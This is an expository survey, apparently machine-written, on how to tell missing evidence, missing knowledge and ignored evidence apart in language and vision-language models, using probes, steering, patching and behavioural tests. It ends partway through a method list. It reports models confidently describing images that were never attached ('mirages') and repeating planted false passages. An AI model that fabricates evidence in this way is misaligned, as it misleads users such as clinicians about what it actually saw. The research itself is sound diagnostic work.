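# How models represent missing evidence, missing knowledge and ignored evidence

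## Three causes of an unsupported answer and how to look for them inside a model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also accepts images. Both learn many facts in training, but people often ask them questions that they should not answer from those facts, such as whether a contract allows subletting, what a chest X-ray shows, or what a search just found about a company. The passage or image in the input that settles such a question is the *evidence*. A *grounded answer* depends on the evidence and would change if the evidence changed in a relevant way.

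Models also give unsupported answers, which can read exactly like grounded ones. With *missing evidence*, the input lacks the information needed to answer the question. With a *knowledge gap*, the model cannot produce the correct answer from its weights, the numbers set during training. With *prior override*, the input contains the evidence, but the model contradicts it and follows its *prior*, the answer it favours before taking the evidence into account. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by changing the input and observing the answer. It is much less clear whether the cases also differ in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. If they do, software could use those numbers to detect an unsupported answer as it forms and choose a remedy that fits the cause, since searching for more documents does little when the model ignores the one it already has.

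### One question, four passages

In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained question-answering models on several versions of the same item. One of their items can illustrate all the definitions. The question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The original passage lists Ukraine's seven neighbours, including Belarus and Romania. A second version replaces "Ukraine" with "Brazil" throughout. A third leaves the passage empty, and a fourth substitutes an unrelated text about a Hindu epic.

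If a model receives the original passage and correctly answers "Ukraine", the answer could have come from the passage or from *stored knowledge*, the facts a model can produce from its weights without the evidence (also called parametric knowledge). The altered passage helps distinguish the two sources because it supports a different answer. Aharoni and colleagues took the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model and trained it only on ordinary passages. It gave the passage's answer 79% of the time on original passages and 67% on altered ones. Some of the correct answers on the originals therefore probably relied on stored knowledge, though a passage that places Brazil next to Belarus is odd enough to cause other errors too.

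*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for missing evidence. The context is sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. The answer need not be true, so the Brazil passage is sufficient, while the empty passage and the Hindu epic are not. A passage can be on topic and still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The test depends only on the question and the context, so an insufficient passage is insufficient for every model, including one that has memorised the answer. The strongest models Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

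A knowledge gap can be detected, if at all, only when the passage is removed. A model that still answers "Ukraine" has the fact, while one that answers "Moldova" may lack it or may have been confused by the wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations by whether the model had the knowledge, and counts a fact as accessible if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. Trying more rewordings can only reduce the number of apparent gaps, so a measured rate of knowledge gaps is an upper bound. The paper's labels stabilized after about ten rewordings. It adds that nobody can verify from outside the model whether a fact is absent from the weights or present but inaccessible.

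Establishing prior override takes two runs, one without the passage and one with it. Here, the model answers "Ukraine" without a passage and still answers "Ukraine" when the passage says Brazil. That answer is true, even though the passage doesn't support it. If the document were up to date and the model's memory were outdated, the same behaviour would produce a false answer. Whether the model should follow the passage depends on the task. "Brazil" is the right reply if the user asks for an answer from the document, but not if the user asks for the model's own knowledge.

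There is a further way to go wrong with good evidence in hand. Given the original passage, a model might answer "Hungary", which appears in the list and borders Romania but not Belarus. If the model does not also say "Hungary" without the passage, no prior is to blame, and the case is *misread evidence*. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a legal example in which a model took facts about two separate defendants as related and merged them in its answer. (Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means searching a document collection and putting the results in the model's input.)

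Misreading may be common. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) examines 6,000 answers to questions that draw on several paragraphs. Of these, 2,758 did not exactly match the reference answer, and in 1,510 of those the model had processed every paragraph that the benchmark marks as necessary. The 1,510 is an upper bound on misreadings, because exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Some of the 1,510 could also be overrides, which can't be ruled out without a run that withholds the paragraphs.

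### Input, weights and computation

The three causes of an unsupported answer concern different things. Missing evidence is a fact about the input, and a person can establish it without running any model. A knowledge gap is a fact about the weights and persists whatever passage the model is given. Prior override happens in a particular computation. The input and the weights together determine that computation, but inspecting the passage or listing what the model has memorised won't reveal an override in advance. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time when it came alone and 85.1% when the model had first committed to its own answer, with the same weights, questions and sentences in both conditions.

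The causes can occur together because they are facts about different things. A model that never learned the answer and is given an empty passage has both missing evidence and a knowledge gap. Override excludes missing evidence by definition, but it can occur with a knowledge gap, since a model that lacks the correct answer can still have a strong false one. For example, if a model outputs "Moldova" every time it has no passage, and still outputs "Moldova" when the passage names Ukraine, it has both a knowledge gap and a prior override.

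Language models can have strong false priors. *KScope* (2025) reports that, without context, models more often give one consistent answer, right or wrong, than split among several. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without the passage. On 54 of 400 questions, the model gave the same correct answer either way. On 41, it was right with the passage but settled on a single wrong answer without it. On another 175, it was right with the passage but gave varying answers without it.

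A wrong answer given without the supporting passage is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. In van Buuren's example of a settled wrong answer, a model was asked what AFC stands for. It answered "American Football Conference" when it had a passage on the Super Bowl and "Asian Football Confederation", a real body with the same abbreviation, when it did not. But without any passage, the same model correctly named the Denver Broncos as the AFC's team in Super Bowl 50, so it evidently had some knowledge of the American conference. Removing the passage had removed a clue to which AFC the question meant.

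The table shows the combinations for the border question. "Moldova" stands for a false prior, and "reread" means processing the same evidence again with an instruction to answer from it.

| Passage | Answer without any passage | Answer given | Case | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine | Evidence and stored knowledge agree | Answer |
| Names Ukraine | Moldova, or varies | Ukraine | Knowledge gap that the evidence fills | Answer |
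| Empty or unrelated | Ukraine | Ukraine | Missing evidence, stored knowledge available | Retrieve. Failing that, abstain if the answer must rest on a document; otherwise answer and say that it comes from memory |
| Empty or unrelated | Varies | Any | Missing evidence and knowledge gap, weak prior | Retrieve, otherwise abstain |
| Empty or unrelated | Always Moldova | Moldova | Missing evidence and knowledge gap, strong false prior | Retrieve, otherwise abstain |
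| Names Brazil | Ukraine | Ukraine | Prior override by a true prior | Reread if the task is to follow the passage; if the task is to state the truth, answer and point out the disagreement |
| Names Ukraine | Always Moldova | Moldova | Prior override by a false prior, with a knowledge gap | Reread |
| Names Ukraine | Ukraine | Hungary | Misread evidence | Reread |
| One names Ukraine, another Brazil | Any | Either | Conflicting evidence | Report the conflict, or retrieve a source that resolves it |

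Researchers differ on how to classify the case in the last row. Joren and colleagues classify contradictory context as insufficient. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) treat it as separate from both sufficient and insufficient evidence, because they consider a confident answer from contradictory documents a different failure from an answer with no supporting documents.

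Some practical schemes group these causes together. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a repair method for RAG systems, first checks whether the evidence was sufficient. If it was not, the method checks the search query. A faulty query needs rewriting, while a sound query that found nothing points to a problem with the search engine. If the evidence was sufficient, the method classes any remaining failure as a reasoning error, whether the model misinterpreted the evidence or ignored it. Rereading the evidence may repair both kinds of failure. But misinterpreting evidence and ignoring it need not come from the same process inside the model, and researchers who train a detector on the combined category cannot tell which one it detects. The mix of cases also varies with the source of the data. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025)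 reports that conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, which are common in synthetic test sets, are rare in documents that real searches return.

When evidence is missing from the input, a model may not represent its absence. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can detect text that someone has removed from a document. The models of that year did poorly, but explicit placeholders at the gaps helped a great deal. Missing knowledge is an absence in the weights, so a given run could show at most a trace of it, such as a failed lookup. An override, in which the model ignores evidence it has, is an event, so it should in principle happen at a particular place in the model. Several of these conditions may also feed one general signal of uncertainty and leave no separate traces.

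### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe along with the main methods for studying it. The model turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer adds to each vector and never simply replaces it. The running vector at a token position is the *residual stream*:

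stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*Attention heads* and *multi-layer perceptrons* (MLPs) make these additions. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the end of the border question can give heavy weight to the position of "Ukraine" in the passage and copy information from there. An MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information accumulated there. Researchers have traced much factual recall to MLPs. Heads tend to supply the passage's answer and MLPs the remembered one, but many components contribute to both. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token. A vision-language model typically also turns the image into vectors, which have their own positions beside the text.

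A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a given input. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. Many studies use the residual stream activations at the last token of the prompt, because that position can draw on the whole prompt and the model has not yet started its answer. Huq and colleagues do this to try to distinguish sufficient, insufficient and conflicting evidence.

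Researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for missing evidence, they run many questions with matching and with unrelated passages, record the activations, label each run by whether the passage matched, and fit the classifier. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies a threshold. Researchers measure the probe's success on new questions by its accuracy or its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, so careful researchers also train the probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues give the standard measure, selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

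The weights of a linear probe define a *direction* in activation space along which the property varies. A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations in each of two groups of runs and subtract one average from the other. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction *v* to an activation *h* while the model is running, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength. If *v* is the average from runs where the model answered from the passage minus the average from runs where it answered from memory, steering with a positive *α* on the Brazil passage should push the answer from "Ukraine" towards "Brazil".

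*Ablation* instead removes something. A researcher can set a head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, or can remove the part of *h* that lies along a direction. If the behaviour then breaks down, it depended on that part. Barez and colleagues stress that an ablation without effect does not prove that the model made no use of what was removed, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route. Erasure can also damage neighbouring information or leave some of the target behind.

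*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. The altered passages suit this method because the Ukraine and Brazil prompts differ by only one name. The researcher records an activation in the Brazil run, inserts it at the same layer and position in the Ukraine run, and lets the computation continue. The researcher then measures how much the output changes, usually using the score for "Ukraine" minus the score for "Brazil". A large shift towards "Brazil" means that the copied activation carries information that helps determine the answer. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where the model carries information about the passage's answer.

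### Decodable, separately represented, used

If a probe for missing evidence scores an AUROC of 0.95, the property is *decodable* from the activations. The score doesn't show that the model has *a representation of its own* for the property, or that it *uses* that representation in answering, though papers easily move from one claim to the next. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the property is absent, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that it may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

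Missing evidence and missing knowledge each tend to occur with other properties, which makes it hard to show that a model represents them separately. Unrelated passages share fewer words with the question than matching ones do, and questions that a model cannot answer from memory tend to concern obscure people and places. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting word overlap, obscurity or the model's general tendency to decline. A probe for missing evidence and a probe for missing knowledge could both score well by detecting the same signal. This is possible even if the probes point in different directions, because two groups of activations that lie far apart can be separable along many directions. Better designs hold one condition fixed while varying the other, or train a probe on one condition and test it on the other. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes doing the reverse of probing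 and predicting the activations from a list of properties. This can test whether missing evidence explains anything about the activations that word overlap and obscurity do not.

To say that a model uses a piece of information is to make a causal claim, which only an intervention can test. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a small vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank grid, then compared probes with patching at every layer. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the total count from the position of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse at the same positions, yet moving one shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's answer from one to two. A study that used only probes would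 have pointed to the wrong layers. The network has 12 layers and the images are artificial, so the result shows that such mismatches can occur, but not how often they occur in a large language model.

Evidence suggests that it is not rare for a probe to decode information that has little effect on a language model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between a category and its members were linearly decodable in all four models tested. However, the influence of the decoded directions on the models' predictions varied widely, and in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B it was often low despite reasonable decoding accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into many small features and ranks them twice, once by their weight in a probe and once by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Features that ranked high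 on both lists consistently influenced the output. Many that ranked high only for the probe seem to be by-products with little effect on the output.

A direction that steers behaviour may not be the only representation of the property, or the whole of it, as Barez and colleagues note about directions that control refusal. It may also control something broader than the property it is named after. Suppose adding a direction from a missing-evidence probe makes the model decline to answer the border question. If the model declines as readily with the Ukraine passage as with the Hindu epic, the direction controls *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient. The experiment would not show whether anything in the model represents the missing evidence itself.

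## Behavioural tests that remove or change the evidence

Companies keep the weights of most leading models private, so outside researchers usually can't read those models' activations. But researchers can still change the evidence they give a model and compare its answers. If the answer doesn't change to match the evidence, there may be several explanations, and researchers need further tests to narrow them down.

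### Taking a passage away

The study of GPT-4o-mini that supplied the AFC example does this by degrees. Van Buuren took 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph, and picked one question about each. Besides the runs with the whole paragraph and with none, there were runs with only its first part. The ten answers in each condition were one to three words long. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and confidence is the share of the most frequent answer, right or wrong. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

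H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples that give answer k. H ranges from 0, when all ten samples agree, to ln 10 (about 2.3), when all ten differ.

One question is about the theme of Super Bowl 50. With the paragraph, the model always answered "Golden anniversary", so accuracy and confidence were 1 and entropy was 0. Van Buuren's worked example lists five answers given without the paragraph: "Celebration of Champions" twice, and "Celebration of greatness", "Legacy Game" and "Broncos vs. Panthers" once each. Accuracy fell to 0, confidence fell to 2/5, or 0.4, and entropy rose to −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.33. On the AFC question, accuracy also fell from 1 to 0 but entropy stayed at 0, so entropy, unlike accuracy, distinguishes the settled false prior on that question from the guessing on this one.

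Van Buuren sorts the 400 questions into regimes on this basis:

| Regime | Accuracy with the passage | Accuracy without it | Entropy without it | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 1 | 1 | About 0 | 54 |
| Biased | 1 | 0 | About 0 | 41 |
| Uncertain | 1 | Any | Above 0 | 175 |
| Other | Below 1 | Any | Any | 130 |

The "other" group is not defined separately, but the first three rows cover every question that the model always got right with the passage, so the remaining 130 must be questions that it got wrong at least once even with the passage. That group contains any prior overrides, along with misread evidence and acceptable answers that the strict scoring rejected. The regimes therefore describe how the model answers without evidence, but give little information about why it fails with evidence. The uncertain regime is also broad. A question that the model answered correctly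 nine times out of ten without the passage can count as uncertain, as does the Super Bowl theme question.

Confidence was a poor warning of wrong answers. On the 148 questions where the passage mattered most, accuracy fell to 0.05 as the passage was removed, while confidence fell only to 0.52. Entropy was a better warning, but van Buuren had chosen these questions partly because their entropy was high without the passage. In the full sample, with half of each passage left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for confidence. Entropy also rises when a model words the same answer differently, so a model that paraphrases a lot looks more uncertain than it is.

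### Irrelevant passages and the instruction to abstain

Researchers can also replace the evidence with text that has nothing to do with the question. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, compressed to fit on a laptop. The model answered factual questions under three conditions, with 147 runs in each:

| Input | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
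| Three passages that a search returned | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. A knowledge gap therefore can't explain most of these abstentions, but the prompt can, because it instructed the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. Under that instruction, the model should abstain when a passage is irrelevant, even if it knows the answer. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the search failed. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with the passages that the search had found.

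The runs without passages used a different instruction, which told the model to answer from its own knowledge. The comparison therefore changes both the passages and the instruction, and irrelevant text alone may partly suppress stored knowledge. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which an unrelated passage made six models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of cases. But the strongest models in Joren and colleagues' study often gave correct answers when the context was insufficient, so irrelevant text does not always lead to abstention. Giving the model irrelevant passages and permission to use its own knowledge would isolate the effect of the instruction, but Fasolino did not include that condition. The 147 runs also cover only 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects.

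The abstention on Kaepernick looks the same from the outside as that of a model with no information about him. False passages can also cause abstention. When Fasolino made retrieved passages false, the model abstained in 35% of runs with one false passage and 63% with three. Of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood, 57.6% also declined to commit to an answer, typically by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient.

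### When models follow a passage against memory

Published estimates of how often models resist a contradicting passage differ widely. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the passage about 96% of the time. The proposed explanation is that researchers had mixed up three situations, which Jeripity Venkata also calls regimes, though they have nothing to do with van Buuren's:

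- The model sees a single passage, and nothing in the prompt brings up its own answer. Here the quality of the passage should matter most. The 2021 study swapped names in existing text, which can leave passages that don't hang together, while the 2024 study used fluent counter-evidence.
- The model has already given its own answer when it meets the passage. Now the strength of its stored knowledge should matter most.
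- The prompt states which source to use. This should outweigh the other factors.

The main experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and paired each with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. It used Wikipedia page views as a measure of how often each subject appeared in training data. A smaller test used 100 of these questions and changed only the instruction. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

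| Model | Sentence alone | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence 100% of the time on the same 100 questions. Changing the instruction moved GPT-5.5 from 100% to 6.1%, with the evidence and the weights unchanged. No other factor in the study had as large an effect. A test of whether a model relies on its evidence therefore also measures how it interprets and follows instructions.

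The last column shows how hard it is to infer a cause from the answers. DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence 70.8% of the time even when told not to. It may have failed to follow the instruction, or it may have had no answer of its own, since it got only 39.6% of the questions right without a passage. Both probably contribute. It followed the sentence less often for famous subjects (39.4%) than for obscure ones (76.5%), as one would expect if knowledge gaps were part of the cause. But 39.4% is still far above the rate for the three closed models, which was 3% or less.

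Small changes in the set-up also matter. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the prompt only reminded it of its earlier answer ("You said ..."), but 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn. Some of the false sentences were also absurd, such as one naming Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model that rejects this sentence may be judging the evidence rather than ignoring it. The explanation that passage quality accounts for the gap between 47% and 96% rests on comparing the two older studies, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary passage quality.

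### Detecting that text is gone

A model that abstains when evidence is missing must in some way respond to its absence. *AbsenceBench* tests a simple form of this. The model receives a document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and must list the missing elements. The 4,302 items are poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed elements that are missing with the share of missing elements that the model lists.

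The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on code. A short conventional program could solve every item. Three of the models were far better at finding inserted foreign lines than removed lines, scoring about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code for insertions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the contrast between insertions and omissions is still informative.

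The researchers' explanation is that attention works by looking up positions in the input, and a deleted line leaves no position to look up. As evidence, they report that inserting the words "missing line" at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier under almost any explanation.

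*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in language models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors. A panel confirmed 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. Markers can't help here, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

In ordinary cases of missing evidence, the question indicates what the passage should contain. A passage on a Hindu epic, for example, visibly fails to match a question about the neighbours of Belarus. To find a missing line of verse in AbsenceBench, a model has to compare two long texts. A model could therefore do badly on AbsenceBench and still recognise that an unrelated passage doesn't answer a question.

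### Questions about images that nobody attached

A starker test for vision-language models is to ask about an image without attaching one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) calls a response a *mirage* if the model describes the nonexistent image without any sign of doubt. Its benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open questions without images, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judges each response, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentions a missing image nor expresses uncertainty.

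The models tested include GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average they produced mirages over 60% of the time. The details were specific but inconsistent. Shown no slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate. Adding an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The wording of the prompt strongly affected whether the model abstained, as it did with Fasolino's passages, but here the instruction to rely on the evidence made abstention rarer. One difference is that Fasolino's prompt gave the model the option to abstain, while this one presupposes that an image exists.

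Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks. Four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This "mirage score" overstates how much the models can infer from the text, because it doesn't account for lucky guesses. On the one benchmark made up of yes/no questions, a model that got 80% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. But guessing can't explain another result. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On new questions, it beat both the leading vision-language models and, by more than ten percentage points, the average radiologist. The questions evidently contained enough clues to be answered correctly without the images.

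Another comparison gave GPT-5.1 either the question alone or the question with a statement that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. The added text lowered its accuracy on most kinds of question. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems, accuracy was lower with the added text in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes of operation, one in which it proceeds as if an image existed and a more cautious one for guessing, but they say that this account of the mechanism is an inference. The scores are also compatible with a single process that puts less effort into a question when the prompt asks for a guess.

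Mirages remain common in later tests. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3–75.0% in 14 models, using unrelated and blank images. Training reduced the rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), but the models also refused more often when the image was valid. The training eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages came from real images of the right kind but not the ones the question was about, such as another patient's scan.

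Current models also often fail to report that part of an object is missing from a photograph. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 452 pairs of photographs. Each pair has an original and a version with one essential part edited out, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and the models were asked whether that part was visible. They answered 94–100% of the questions correctly for the originals but reported the missing part as not visible in only 40–70% of the edited versions. People scored 98%. Unlike a prompt with a missing attachment, the edited photograph contains the evidence needed to answer, so these errors are cases of prior override or misread evidence. The answers don't show whether a model failed to detect the gap or detected it and still answered from its prior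 about how the object usually looks.

Asking a model directly about its evidence is unreliable, because a model can answer a question correctly and still misdescribe the evidence. In Shan, Zhuo and colleagues' *EviBench* (2026), models answer questions about products from images, video, speech and text, some of which are missing or contradictory. They must also state whether the evidence is complete, incomplete but sufficient, insufficient or in conflict. The model with the highest answer accuracy (86.8%) described the evidence correctly in only 38.5% of cases.

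### Splitting the failure into stages

Two studies try to find the point at which a model's use of an image fails. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replace the image with a black rectangle and take three measurements. These measurements require access to the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, which is more access than the answer text alone but less than access to activations.

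The first is whether statements such as "The image is completely black" become more probable. For each of a set of such statements, Hong and Quan average the log-probability per token and subtract the value with the real image from the value with the black one. The largest difference is the score:

LAD = maxₐ [S(a | black image) − S(a | real image)]

The letters stand for latent anomaly detection, *a* is a statement, and S is its average log-probability per token given the image and the question. The threshold of 1.5 means that each token has to become about 4.5 times as probable. The second measurement, the visual necessity score, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with the two images, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The third is whether the model gives a content answer to the black image or refuses. Together they sort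 each pair of a question and a model into four modes:

| Mode | Do statements about a black image become more probable? | Do the predictions change? | Response to the black image | Share of 9,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Any | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Little | Any | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Content answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Refusal, or a statement that the image is black | 47.8% |

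The mix depends heavily on the model. Of the nine open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B showed robust refusal 98.0% of the time, while Mistral's Pixtral-12B showed visual sycophancy 71.8% of the time. Accuracy did not reveal how a model failed, since two models with accuracies of 71% and 72% failed mostly in different ways.

Two people read a sample of the responses without knowing the labels. In 20 of the 25 sycophancy cases on which they agreed, the response showed no sign that anything was wrong with the image. From the text alone, a reader could not have told these responses from cases of perceptual blindness, but the measured probabilities differed. Still, a higher probability for "The image is completely black" does not show that this information affected the model's answer. "Sycophancy" is also a loose name, since no user pressured the model.

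The boundaries between the modes depend partly on the choice of thresholds. Halving the threshold for the visual necessity score changes the share of visual sycophancy to 35.8%, and doubling it changes the share to 14.7%. An error in the first versions of the paper had a larger effect. Those versions diagnosed sycophancy whenever the model's own response was more probable than a fixed refusal sentence. This is nearly always the case, even when the response is itself a refusal, so 4,299 refusals counted as sycophancy and the reported share was 75.9%. Hong and Quan have withdrawn that figure.

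A test with a black image can't detect prior override because it removes the evidence. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, keep the real image. In their main example, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." They focus on cases where a model answers "volleyball" both from the caption alone and with the image. Before attributing the error to the prior, they use separate yes/no questions to check what the model can recognise in the image: whether soccer is being played, whether the women are playing soccer, and whether the women are playing volleyball.

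Models that stuck to the prior usually identified the correct object and relationship but failed to reject the false alternative. Google's Gemma 3 4B, for instance, passed the object check in 92.9% of these cases and the relationship check in 87.5%, but rejected the false alternative in only 16.1%. Many apparent overrides may therefore involve a poor reading of the image, or a tendency to say yes, as well as a strong prior.

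Models that passed every check usually gave the right word. Across five small open models, final accuracy after passing all checks was 93–98% when the prior was weaker and 90–96% when it was very strong. To test the influence of the prior, Fang and colleagues reworded captions to make the wrong word less likely without changing the visual content. In one caption, a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to her" became one she is "holding in front of her". In the 100 pairs they built for each model, such changes could switch the final answer while the answers to the checks stayed correct. This is about as close as a behavioural test comes to isolating prior override. However, the researchers selected the pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common they are. Rewording can also affect an answer in ways other than through the prior. Finally, the checks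 run as separate prompts, so a model that recognises soccer when a question mentions it may not have used that information while completing the caption.

### Same output, different causes

The same uncertainty affects every comparison between runs. If a model gives the same correct answer with and without an image, it may have ignored the image in the first run, or it may have read the answer from the image and then recalled or guessed it in the second. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats a label obtained by comparing the two responses as a proxy for reliance on the image, which can't be determined from the output alone. Altered evidence, such as the Brazil passage, resolves this uncertainty only if the model switches to the altered answer. If it doesn't, the reason could still be a strong prior, a misreading, a justified doubt about the evidence or an instruction to use memory.

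Removing an input also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* notes that training data contain no absent or mismatched images, so training does not determine how a model should respond to them. The model's behaviour can therefore depend on how the researcher removes the evidence. Hong and Quan repeated their test with random noise instead of a black rectangle. Pixtral-12B invented content for 91.0% of the black images and 52.3% of the noise images, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 45.8% of the black images and 67.9% of the noise images. For both models, neither figure is the true rate of answering without evidence. Blurring an image step by step avoids an abrupt change, but the outputs still show only when the answer changes, not which process inside the model changed it.

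## Internal signals of missing evidence and of missing knowledge

Most probing work on unsupported answers concerns whether the passage contains the answer or whether the model knows the person or thing the question is about. Probes decode both fairly well, but what they respond to is less clear.

### Decoding that a passage lacks the answer

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model that wrongly answers an unanswerable question still represents the question as unanswerable. The researchers used three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. The passages without answers were close to the question's topic. For Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the researchers took the paragraph from the same article that was most similar to the question, excluding the one that annotators had marked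 as the answer.

The models rarely declined to answer. On Natural Questions, Google's Flan-T5 had an F1 score of 5.7 out of 100 for declining at the right times. A hint in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised the score to 85.6, although such hints also made the models somewhat worse on answerable questions. A linear probe trained on 800 examples, using last-layer activations at the first token of the reply, could separate answerable from unanswerable questions even without the hint. A probe trained on one dataset also worked on others.

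A plot of one model's activations showed three groups: answerable questions, unanswerable questions that the model declined, and unanswerable questions that it answered anyway. So even when the model answered, its activations differed depending on whether the passage contained the answer.

### The unanswerability direction

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a single direction that would detect unanswerable questions more reliably across datasets. They used four datasets and two instruction-tuned models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. One of the datasets, RepLiQA, consists of documents that people wrote for it and that are not on the web, so the models can't answer from stored knowledge. They prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

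The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on answerable and unanswerable questions. Record the activation *h* at every layer, at each of the few token positions between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.
2. For each layer and position, compute a candidate direction: **v** = mean of *h* over unanswerable questions − mean of *h* over answerable questions.
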